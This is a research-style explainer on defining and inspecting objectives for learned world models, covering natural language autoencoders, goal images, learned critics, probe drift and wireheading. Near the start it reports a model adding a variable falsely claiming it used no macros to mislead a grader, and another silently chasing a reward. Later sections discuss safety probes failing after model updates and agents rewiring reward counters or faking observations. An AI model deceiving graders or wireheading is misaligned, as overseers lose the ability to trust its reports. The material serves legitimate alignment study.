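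A *natural language autoencoder* has one network that describes an activation in English and another that rebuilds the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A description gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, so the method does not need a set of questions with known answers. The descriptions in the paper preserved enough information to account for 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

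These descriptions revealed reasoning that the models had not written down. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite being told not to, and added a variable indicating that it had used no macros. The autoencoder described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while showing it a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the autoencoder's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, so the description had captured something that influenced its choice.

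Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation influenced the choice but question whether it amounts to a belief about rewards. They raise a similar objection to evidence that the autoencoder detects when a model believes it is being tested. Its descriptions mention testing less often when researchers make a test more realistic, but this would also happen if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looks.

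They argue more broadly that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this with an experiment in which an autoencoder's training started with entirely implausible descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as ordinary autoencoders did, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found a substantial rate of false claims about the input text. They advise users to look for themes that recur across many descriptions and to confirm them by other means. Reading the input lets people check claims about it, but not claims about what the model believes.

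Applying these tools to a robot's world model would be harder still. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both start as copies of the language model they read, so they share its concepts and can write English. A world model trained only on video produces no sentences, so a copy of it could not translate its predictions into words. FOREWARN, a robot system that describes predicted outcomes in words, instead uses a separate model trained on handwritten descriptions. People can write such descriptions only for outcomes they understand, and on those outcomes a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers.

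## How are objectives defined over a learned latent state?

The delivery robot's written objective included a penalty of 30 if the vase broke. A program can compute that penalty only if it has a variable for whether the vase is broken, and a learned latent state contains only unlabelled numbers. Designers can instead connect their goal to those numbers by supplying a picture of the goal, describing it in words, or training a network to score latent states.

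### Goal images

A designer can photograph the desired result, encode the photograph as a latent state $z_g$, and penalize the distance between $z_g$ and the last state of the rollout:

$$c = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_1.$$

V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot arm, minimizes this cost. The subscript 1 denotes the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two latent states, which contain 360,448 numbers each.

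The encoder had already learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers kept it fixed and trained the world model on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. They inferred the actions from the gripper's recorded positions. They kept failed attempts and used no rewards, task descriptions or success labels, so a person specifies what the robot should do only through the photograph.

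*V-JEPA 2* compares this planner with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions and also received goal images. Each figure below averages the results from two laboratories, with 10 trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
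| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the planner also had more help with the longer task. A person had already divided it into three stages and photographed each one, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner used the first photograph as its goal for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

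A later test suggests that distance to a goal image can be a poor guide to which object matters. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave V-JEPA 2-AC a goal image and 16 ready-made motions to choose from in a simulated scene with several objects. The model completed 25 of 70 trials, and the researchers attributed all 45 failures to choosing the wrong object or destination. The simulated images differed from the real video the model had trained on, which may have contributed to the failures.

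A goal image cannot express "without breaking anything". This cost scores only the final state, so breaking a vase outside the image does not increase the cost. If the goal image shows the vase intact, breaking it does increase the distance, but by an amount that depends on the encoder and that nobody chose. Irrelevant differences, such as a moved chair, also increase the distance.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much the choice of goal image matters on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. Their best planner without intermediate goals succeeded in 52% of episodes when the goal image came from the same episode, and in 32% when the image showed the same task completed from a different starting arrangement, where the objects could be in other positions.

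### Descriptions in words

People can write an instruction before the robot acts, without having to arrange the scene and photograph it. One way to use the instruction is to turn it into a target latent state. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) trains a small network to produce this target from the current latent state and the instruction, using 40,000 simulated scenes with a sentence for each stage of the task.

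Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, predict five targets, $z_1$ to $z_5$, spaced along the way to the goal. Their cost finds the predicted state that comes closest to each target:

$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \lambda^k \min_{h} \, \lVert \hat z_h - z_k \rVert^2.$$

The method uses a smoothed version of the minimum, and $\lambda$ can give earlier targets more weight. It needs 10,000 expert demonstrations labelled with instructions. On a grid where entering water ended the attempt, it succeeded in 84% of trials at one difficulty level, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated the same demonstrations.

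The instructions named a destination but no route around the water, so the planner relied on targets from a network that had learned from experts' successful routes. This is one way for an unwritten requirement to enter an objective. The requirement's effect depended on the exact form of the cost. When the researchers smoothed the minimum so much that every target pulled on every predicted state, the cost favoured straight lines and success fell to zero.

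Li and colleagues avoid training on labelled instructions. They start with a model that others had trained to find videos matching a text. It can represent a video and a sentence as vectors in the same space, where a small angle between them indicates a good match. The world model predicts the latent state of the future video, and the matching model turns it into a vector $u$. If $v$ is the vector for the instruction, the cost is

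$$c = -\cos(u, v).$$

The planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with instructions and pictures that it had not seen in training. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts to pick up or place an object, including one described only as "the object that can eat". These results depend heavily on the matching model. Given the true future instead of a prediction, the planner solved 93% of the simulated tasks with the original matching model, but only 33% with a smaller model from the same family.

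An instruction can include "without breaking anything", but the score may not fall by much when something breaks. The real-robot instructions only named things to pick up or places to put them, so they did not test prohibitions. In a separate simulation, the instruction named one of three cubes for the planner to push. None of the planner's 300 chosen motions moved either of the other cubes, but only 153 pushed the named cube at least 3 centimetres. Each motion was a straight slide with a narrow fingertip, which made it fairly easy to avoid the other cubes.

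### Trained scorers

If recordings already include rewards, designers can train a *reward head*, a small network that predicts the reward from the agent's internal state. In Dreamer 4, this network also receives a label for the current task, and training minimizes

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p(r_{t+n} \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the network's internal summary at time $t$ and $r_{t+n}$ is the recorded reward $n$ steps later. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the rewards that actually followed.

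Hafner and colleagues used the predicted rewards to train a policy. A planner can instead use a reward head $\hat r$ and a critic $V$ to choose actions directly, by maximizing

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\hat r(\hat z_t) + \gamma^H V(\hat z_H).$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Dreamer 4 uses 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

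A video game can record rewards automatically, but for a household robot someone has to assign scores or build sensors that do so. The reward head learns to predict these scores, so it won't penalize broken vases if the scores didn't. If the scoring penalized breakage but no vase broke in the recordings, the reward head has to extrapolate the penalty from other examples.

When designers care about a particular fact, they can train a probe for it. For a latent state $z$, a probe for a broken vase might estimate the probability

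$$q(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit images that people have labelled "broken" or "intact". Adding $30\,q(\hat z_H)$ to the cost brings back the missing vase term. The probe works only if the latent state contains the information and the labelled images resemble the cases the planner will meet. "Without breaking anything" would require either a probe for each fragile object or a general probe for damage, with labels covering many kinds of object.

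Singh used a probe as an objective in the two-room world described earlier. The probe learned to read the agent's position from 350 labelled images. Its average error was 1.7 units, in a world where goals could be more than 100 units away. The planner minimized the distance between the predicted position and the goal, which raised success on distant goals from 26% to 88%.

Some goals are hard to define but easy to recognize. People can compare two clips, and a learned scorer can be fitted to their choices. If $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the scores the network gives to the states in clip $\sigma$, a common model of the choice is

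$$P(\text{person prefers } \sigma_1 \text{ to } \sigma_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_0))}}.$$

If the first clip scores 2 points higher than the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) collects people's comparisons of imagined trajectories, along with their safety justifications, and plans with the resulting scorer.

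A scorer trained on people's comparisons of clips can learn to penalize breakage without anyone listing the fragile objects, provided people see things break and object to it. It cannot learn about damage the clips don't show, and it may be wrong about unfamiliar outcomes. A planner can exploit those errors.

### Near in latent space, far in steps

A planner that minimizes latent distance needs that distance to shrink as the agent gets closer to achieving the goal. Training a world model to predict well does not guarantee this. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that two world models can both predict perfectly but differ in which of two goals is nearer.

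For example, suppose the latent state has two coordinates. The agent is at (0, 0), one goal is at (1, 0) and another is at (0, 2), so the first goal is nearer. Suppose we then multiply the first coordinate of every latent state by 10 and adjust the world model to match. Its predictions are as accurate as before, but the first goal is now 10 units away and the second is still 2 units away, so the second is nearer. The theorem implies that accurate prediction is no evidence that latent distance is a good objective. It does not imply that latent distance is always misleading.

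In Singh's two-room environment, latent distance was a poor measure of how far the agent was from its goal. Average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart, then hardly changed, reaching 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. It therefore gave a planner far from its goal almost no guidance. Of 37 failed attempts, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. Latent distance also did not reflect the wall between the rooms. Among pairs of positions equally far apart on the map, those on opposite sides of the wall were on average 4% closer in latent space than those in the same room, although moving between them required a detour through the door.

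A distance is the same in both directions, so it also can't represent the fact that some changes are irreversible. Breaking an intact vase may take a single step, but no sequence of actions will restore it.

Alrasheed and colleagues studied how much these problems limit planning. Their planner scored a rollout by its closest approach to the goal, measured by the angle between latent vectors:

$$c = \min_{1\le t\le H}\left[1-\cos(\hat z_t, z_g)\right].$$

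The tasks took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. With five-step rollouts and no new camera images after the first, the planner succeeded in 23% of episodes. Thirty-step rollouts raised this to 36%. Replanning from a new image after every step raised success to 30% with five-step rollouts and 52% with thirty-step rollouts. Some of the benefit of longer rollouts came from extra computation, since thirty-step rollouts with replanning succeeded in 47% of episodes when limited to the same computation as the five-step planner.

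To separate the objective from prediction errors, the researchers replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which made the predictions perfect, and measured the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. Five-step rollouts succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps ahead. A world model with 81 times as many parameters did not extend the range over which five-step rollouts were reliable either.

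Useful actions can increase the distance to the goal at first. For example, a gripper may have to move away from an object's destination to pick the object up. In a test on closing a drawer, with the target twenty steps ahead, about three quarters of random action sequences scored better over five steps than the expert's actions. Intermediate targets five steps ahead raised success to 76%, but the researchers took them from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a robot facing a new task would not have.

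### Learning to estimate the steps that remain

An alternative is to train a network to estimate how many steps separate a state from the goal. Recordings supply the training data without human labels, because two frames 40 steps apart show that the second is reachable from the first in 40 steps. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) and *Time-to-Goal* (2026) both learn costs from the order of events in recordings. *Time-to-Goal* also finds that planning depends on which predicted states are scored. Scoring only the last few allows the planner to take necessary detours.

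Singh's planner reached 98% of distant goals using a cost of this kind as its objective. The cost was worse than the position probe at estimating distance on the map, but it was 24% higher for positions across the wall.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* learns both the evaluation and the search. Its critic, $V(z, z_g)$, estimates the number of steps from a state $z$ to a goal $z_g$. The critic learns from recorded trajectories, treating later states in a recording as goals for earlier ones. In the simplest form of training, each estimate moves towards one plus the estimate for the next state.

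The planner then starts with a plan $\mathbf a_0$ in which every action is zero and repeats three operations. It uses the world model to predict where the current plan $\mathbf a_k$ ends, uses the critic to compute the value $v_k$ of that end state, and calculates the gradient $\mathbf g_k$, which describes how a small change to each action would change the value. A trained network $f$ uses all three to revise the plan:

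$$\mathbf a_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathbf a_k + f(\mathbf a_k, v_k, \mathbf g_k)\right).$$

The clip keeps actions within a range similar to the recorded ones. Training rewards revisions that lower the critic's estimate for the final plan.

In the two-room world, with goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 13% of trials when its objective was latent distance and 73% when its objective was the critic. The learned planner reached 99%, so most of the improvement over latent distance came from changing the objective. On a task of moving a cube to a nearby goal, the learned planner succeeded in 93% of trials and the cross-entropy method with the same critic in 80%. Doing nothing succeeded in 56% of trials, so both figures make the methods look more capable than they are.

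Learned objectives do not always perform best. On a simpler task with a two-jointed arm, switching from latent distance to the critic lowered the cross-entropy method's success rate from 99% to 88%. Alrasheed and colleagues found that scorers trained on demonstrations did no better than the angle between latent vectors. On a second world model, the agent reached only 34% of distant goals using Singh's learned cost, compared with 70% using the position probe.

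### What inspection loses

Someone who reads the delivery robot's handwritten cost can see whether it includes the vase and, if so, how heavily it weighs the vase against delay. A critic can't be read this way, because it turns two latent states into one number through weights that have no individual meaning. People may still be able to decode the rollout and watch what a plan would do, but they can't see which features of the outcome made the plan score well.

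A critic that accurately estimates the time remaining would send the delivery robot through the vase, as the cost function without a vase term did, because damage raises the estimate only when it delays the goal. If the goal is a photograph showing the vase intact, the robot can't reach it after breaking the vase, but the estimates of a critic trained on recordings in which no vase ever breaks may not reflect this.

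People can test a learned objective even though they can't read it. By comparing thousands of pairs of positions, Singh discovered how the learned cost treated the wall. Someone could similarly compare scores for scenes that differ only in whether a vase is broken. Such tests find only the problems testers think to look for, and they have to use predicted states, because those are what the planner scores. On Singh's second world model, the learned cost was wrong by an average of 10 frames on real images but 18 on predicted states, so testing it only on real images would have understated its error.

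The cross-entropy method gives people thousands of scored alternatives to review. When the search is learned too, they have the learned planner's 9 rollouts, which are all revisions of the same plan. A person could watch all 9 but would see few real alternatives, which Karnofsky wanted a tool to display. The rule that produced each revision is also as hard to read as the critic.

A designer can keep part of the objective readable by writing the formula by hand and using probes only to measure its terms. If the cost is 1 per second plus $30\,q$, anyone can see how much time the planner will trade for the vase, and people can check $q$ against labelled images. A handwritten cost can miss things that a learned one captures, as Singh's position probe missed the wall. But the probe did only 10 percentage points worse than the learned cost on the first world model, and it did 36 points better on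 the second.

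## What happens to an objective when the world model's concepts change?

A probe that detects whether a vase is broken works only as long as the latent state represents vases in the same way. World models often keep learning, and further training can move that information to other numbers in the latent state or replace the model's concepts with different ones. The objective then reads the wrong numbers or refers to something the model no longer represents. Researchers call the set of things a model represents its *ontology*. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding what in a learned world model corresponds to the things an objective is about.

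### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to settle what people value before writing the objective.

The article *ontology identification* considers how to make AIXI maximize diamonds. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might predict its observations. The best program may contain a model of every nearby atom, but there is no general rule for finding those atoms in its code. Programmers understand only the program's output, a prediction of what the agent's webcam will record. They could tell AIXI to maximize pictures of diamonds, but it could do that without making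 any diamonds, by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures.

Suppose instead that the programmers know about atoms but not about what atoms are made of, and allow only world models built from indivisible atoms. Each atom has a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four others of type 6. But the real world follows quantum physics, so none of the permitted models describes it directly. Once the agent has seen the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer, and its behavior in the real one is hard to predict.

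A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep making diamond. The article calls this step *utility rebinding*. It takes judgment as well as translation. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The old objective doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the programmers who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. The agent could ask them, but it would first have to work out what "programmers" refers to in its new model.

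A world model's concepts can change without a revolution in physics. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings and engines, and think about atoms only when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of.

### Carrying an objective from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to translate an objective from an old world model to a new one. The objective $U$ gives each state of the old model a score. De Blanc's method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. The new objective, $U \circ \phi$, scores a new state by averaging the old states' scores, weighted by these probabilities.

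The method also needs a map $\psi$ in the other direction. The maps are good if either model can stand in for the other. Starting from a state of the new model, the agent should be able to translate it with $\phi$, predict an action's result in the old model, translate that back with $\psi$, and get the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations. The method therefore minimizes

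$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

Here $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action $x$, and $A$ contains the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

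In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from the new cells to the old ones, found in 10 runs of a simple search, matched each end to the same end, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The translated objective scores the right end 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

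The same map gives less obvious results for other goals. If the agent's goal had been the old second cell, the new second cell would score 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would treat standing in the middle as half a success, although nobody had decided that it was.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would need too much computation. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that programmers understood the old model well enough to write an objective for it. Nobody understands a learned latent state that well. The map also matches states by how they look and behave. If the old model had a single state for "diamond in the vault" and the new one separates real diamonds from perfect fakes, nothing in the method makes the map favour the real ones.

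### Other people's concepts

An agent whose world model never changes still has to deal with two ontologies, its own and that of the people it works for. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smile, which can be forced. People also care about strangers they will never meet. So people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world models.

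An agent that learns from people's reactions can miss this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower if the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank actions instead would require them to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions, such as genetic engineering for a premodern thinker, might not fit into their world model at all.

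An agent that plans with a person's world model can predict no better than the person, but if it plans with its own, that model may not contain the things the person values. Some of those things may not exist at all, such as the ghosts that a person wants to be happy. Trees are more likely to appear in the agent's model, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would have a reason to notice that pattern.

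### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* extends this reasoning from trees to concepts in general. It holds that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because those concepts are good summaries for making predictions. If so, a capable world model will probably contain something close to "vase" and "diamond" both before and after retraining.

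*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some everyday evidence. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concepts that words could refer to. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognize, and engineers have successfully merged parts of different networks.

They also prove when translation is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two photographs of a vase, taken from different sides, but explain them with different latent variables. Bob's variable accounts for everything the photographs have in common, so anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one photograph by looking at the other. Alice's variable is whether the vase is intact, which anyone can tell from either photograph alone. Bob's variable must then determine Alice's, because whether the vase is intact is one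 of the things the photographs have in common.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions, since it accounts for everything the observations share and can be worked out from any one of them. The temperature of a gas is an example. Any large enough part of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one part provide no further information about those in another. If Alice's variable must also account for everything the observations share, she is guaranteed to be able to recover it from whatever variable Bob uses only if it is a natural latent. If the conditions hold approximately, the result does too.

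The theorem gives no such guarantee for a perfect fake diamond, because a photograph can't show whether the diamond is real. Natural latents also don't exist for every set of observations. Even when Bob's variable contains the right information, the theorem doesn't identify where it is, so a designer would still need labels or some other way to find it.

*Natural Abstractions* reviews Wentworth's research at length and questions its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and covers much of the same ground as an earlier post arguing that abstractions depend on the observer. MuZero illustrates this concern because it may ignore anything that doesn't affect its score. An agent can also share our concepts without sharing our values, like the delivery robot whose objective had no term for vases.

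### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that as neural networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the evidence was misleading, because larger networks get higher similarity scores by chance.

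One study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, and shuffled the captions to estimate how similar each pair would appear by chance. Correcting for chance reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure counted how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models had in common, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As capability rose, the models increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

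In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) accept the result about neighbours but not the one about overall similarity. Gröger and colleagues had used the best match among all pairs of layers, and Shi and colleagues show that correcting this maximum for chance can itself remove a trend. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its direction after the correction, so they consider the question of overall similarity open.

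Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a similarity measure and trained ones only 0.612, so a shared architecture accounts for much of the resemblance. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes its results as compatible with real convergence that depends on architecture and on shared training data. The "wide variety" of learners in Wentworth's hypothesis would share neither an architecture nor training data.

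In a more direct test, Li, Ma and colleagues trained world models on top of different frozen image encoders in five simulated environments (*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, 2026). The world models' nearest neighbours generally became more alike during training when the encoders were based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but not with an older type of encoder.

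The researchers then joined the first three layers of one world model to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. In an easy maze, one hybrid reached its goal 90% of the time, compared with 100% for each original model. In a harder navigation task, the same hybrid reached its goal 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Two hybrids whose first layers came from a weaker model reached the goal in 2% and 0% of attempts at this harder task, although the weaker model alone reached it in 56%. Similar neighbourhoods therefore did not guarantee that one model could use another's latent states.

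Two world models could give every situation the same nearest neighbours but at very different distances, so an objective based on latent distance could take very different values in each. An objective that scores a situation using the labels of the most similar known situations should transfer better, provided designers re-encode those known situations with the new model.

### A frozen scorer in a moving space

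An objective can fail in this way even when the world model's concepts stay the same and only their coordinates change. Suppose a latent state has two numbers. The first is high when the vase is intact, and the second runs from −1 in darkness to 1 in bright light. The objective's reward equals the first number. Retraining then rotates the space by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$, while the objective is frozen.

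| Situation | Old latent state | Old score | New latent state | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, ordinary light | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (−0.1, 0.9) | −0.1 |
| Vase broken, ordinary light | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| Vase broken, near darkness | (0.1, −0.8) | 0.1 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 |

The objective no longer distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one, and a planner would now try to turn off the lights. The world model can still predict as accurately as before, so measuring its prediction error would not reveal the problem.

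If the direction that separates intact from broken vases turns by an angle $\theta$, a frozen scorer keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the gap between their scores. That share is zero at 90 degrees and 82% at 35, and real rotations are usually smaller than 90 degrees. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four language models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The relevant direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

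Other probes are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related properties and updated the two language models they read. Storing the models' weights less precisely rarely harmed the probes. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven too inaccurate to use. Across all updates, probes for private information lost at least that much accuracy 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Those last probes used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos, which may explain why he found so little damage.

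Both studies measured whether probes still ranked examples correctly. A planner also needs the scores to keep the same scale. If every score from the vase probe fell by half, the ranking would be unchanged, but the planner would accept only half as much delay to save the vase.

World models can also drift as they continue training. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, studied a smaller relative of Dreamer 4 on simple grid games. He froze a policy that had learned one game and kept training the world model on another. In three runs, the policy's score on the first game fell to 0, 0 and 0.07, below the passing score of 0.6. The additional training had changed the latent states that the frozen policy received.

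### Freezing, realigning and relearning

The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder, as in V-JEPA 2, so that an image always produces the same latent state. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this on a language model whose reward depended partly on encoded text. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of that part of the reward was 0.002 with a frozen encoder and 0.087 with one that kept learning. Freezing only the scorer doesn't help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025), a frozen scorer became less accurate as the rest of the model changed, and the model learned to exploit it.

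An agent with a frozen encoder can't learn to notice anything the encoder discards. Freezing can also make other faults harder to correct. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes a world model with a frozen encoder whose rollouts were almost motionless and in which the robot's arm disappeared. Also training the model on decoded images fixed this without unfreezing the encoder. Freezing the whole world model is more drastic. Nijjer tried it in a single run, which he stopped early. The agent never learned its second game, because it learned only from imagined play and the frozen model could generate only the first game.

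A second remedy is to let the encoder change and translate its output. Designers run the same unlabeled images through the old and new encoders and fit a map from new latent states to old ones. The frozen scorer can then score the translated states. In the example, the map would turn (−0.1, 0.9) back into (0.9, 0.1) and restore the score of 0.9. This map is de Blanc's $\phi$ for continuous latent states, with paired images replacing his search for a match.

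In Duan's tests, such maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost accuracy or reaching a usable level. A rotation may not be enough. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), rotation alone undid only about half the drift, but maps that could also stretch and shift the space restored probes in all nine cases. Designers also have to keep the old encoder or its outputs, and the images have to cover the situations the planner will meet. The translated objective also inherits the old model's blind spots. If the old model couldn't tell real diamonds from fakes, translating new states into old ones discards what the new model has learned about the difference.

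Designers can avoid the translation by describing each state through its similarity to a fixed set of example images, called anchors. Suppose one anchor's old latent state is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.994 to the state (0.9, 0.1). The rotation moves both states, taking the anchor to (0, 1), and their similarity is still 0.994, so a scorer that uses similarities gives the same score. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes that use anchors lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average when one language model was fine-tuned to refuse requests. Anchors protect less well against other changes. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that the anchors' latent states drift during reinforcement learning, which can make the instability worse unless designers smooth those states over time.

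The remaining option is to relearn the objective. Duan found that retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but had moved. Nijjer's agent kept relearning its reward by training on recordings of every earlier game along with the current one. After four games, its reward head was as good as ever at recognizing success in the game that its policy always forgot.

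Relearning is easy if designers have kept their labelled images, because they can encode them again with the new model and refit the scorer. They need new labels when the new model draws distinctions that the old labels ignored. For example, someone who labelled lumps of carbon as "diamond" or "not diamond" would have to decide whether lumps made of carbon-14 can count as diamond.

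## Does planning with an explicit objective prevent wireheading?

Suppose a robot has to bring diamonds to a vault, and a counter at the door sends it a reward for each one that arrives. A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward might choose to fetch diamonds, but it might also choose to rewire the counter. Rewiring the counter is an example of *wireheading*, getting a high score by interfering with the process that produces it. The name comes from a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains.

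An explicit planner seems well placed to avoid wireheading. Its world model can predict that the vault will be empty as well as that the counter will be rewired, and its objective could score the vault's contents instead of the counter's reading. Whether the planner wireheads depends on what its objective takes as input.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would deceive themselves if they could. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on the world's output.

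The agents are versions of the theoretical agent AIXI, and Ring and Orseau assume that they have explored enough to discover what the box does. The four agents differ in what they score:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximizes a reward that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to report the maximum reward at every step.
- The *goal-seeking agent* has a goal written into its program. It scores 1 when its observations show that it has achieved the goal, and later success counts for less. It programs the box to show it those observations.
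- The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to output a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. Output that it programmed itself tells it little about the world outside, so it does not keep using the box.

An agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, and let $\bar r$ be the reward that the reinforcement-learning agent expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

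$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the score, so if it needs 3 steps to fake the right observations and 10 to achieve the goal, a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128, is enough.

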